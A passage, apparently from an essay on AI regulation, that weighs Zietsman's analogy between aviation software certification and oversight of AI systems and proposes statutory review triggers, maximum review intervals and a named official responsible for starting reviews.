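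The comparison has limits. Zietsman presents it as an analogy and accepts that aviation's methods for certifying software don't work for AI systems, because engineers can't trace an AI system's behavior to written requirements in the same way. In aviation, one company applies for approval of one tool, while a freeze covers thousands of companies and no single company is responsible for the evidence. AI also changes so often that a strict rule could require constant requalification, and an overworked agency might start approving everything.

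Zietsman's proposal for documents that govern AI systems could reduce these problems if legislators adapted it to statutes. Each document would name the events that require a review, the maximum interval between reviews, and the person responsible for starting one. In an AI law, the maximum interval would limit the damage from a missed signal, and a court could order the named official to start a review.
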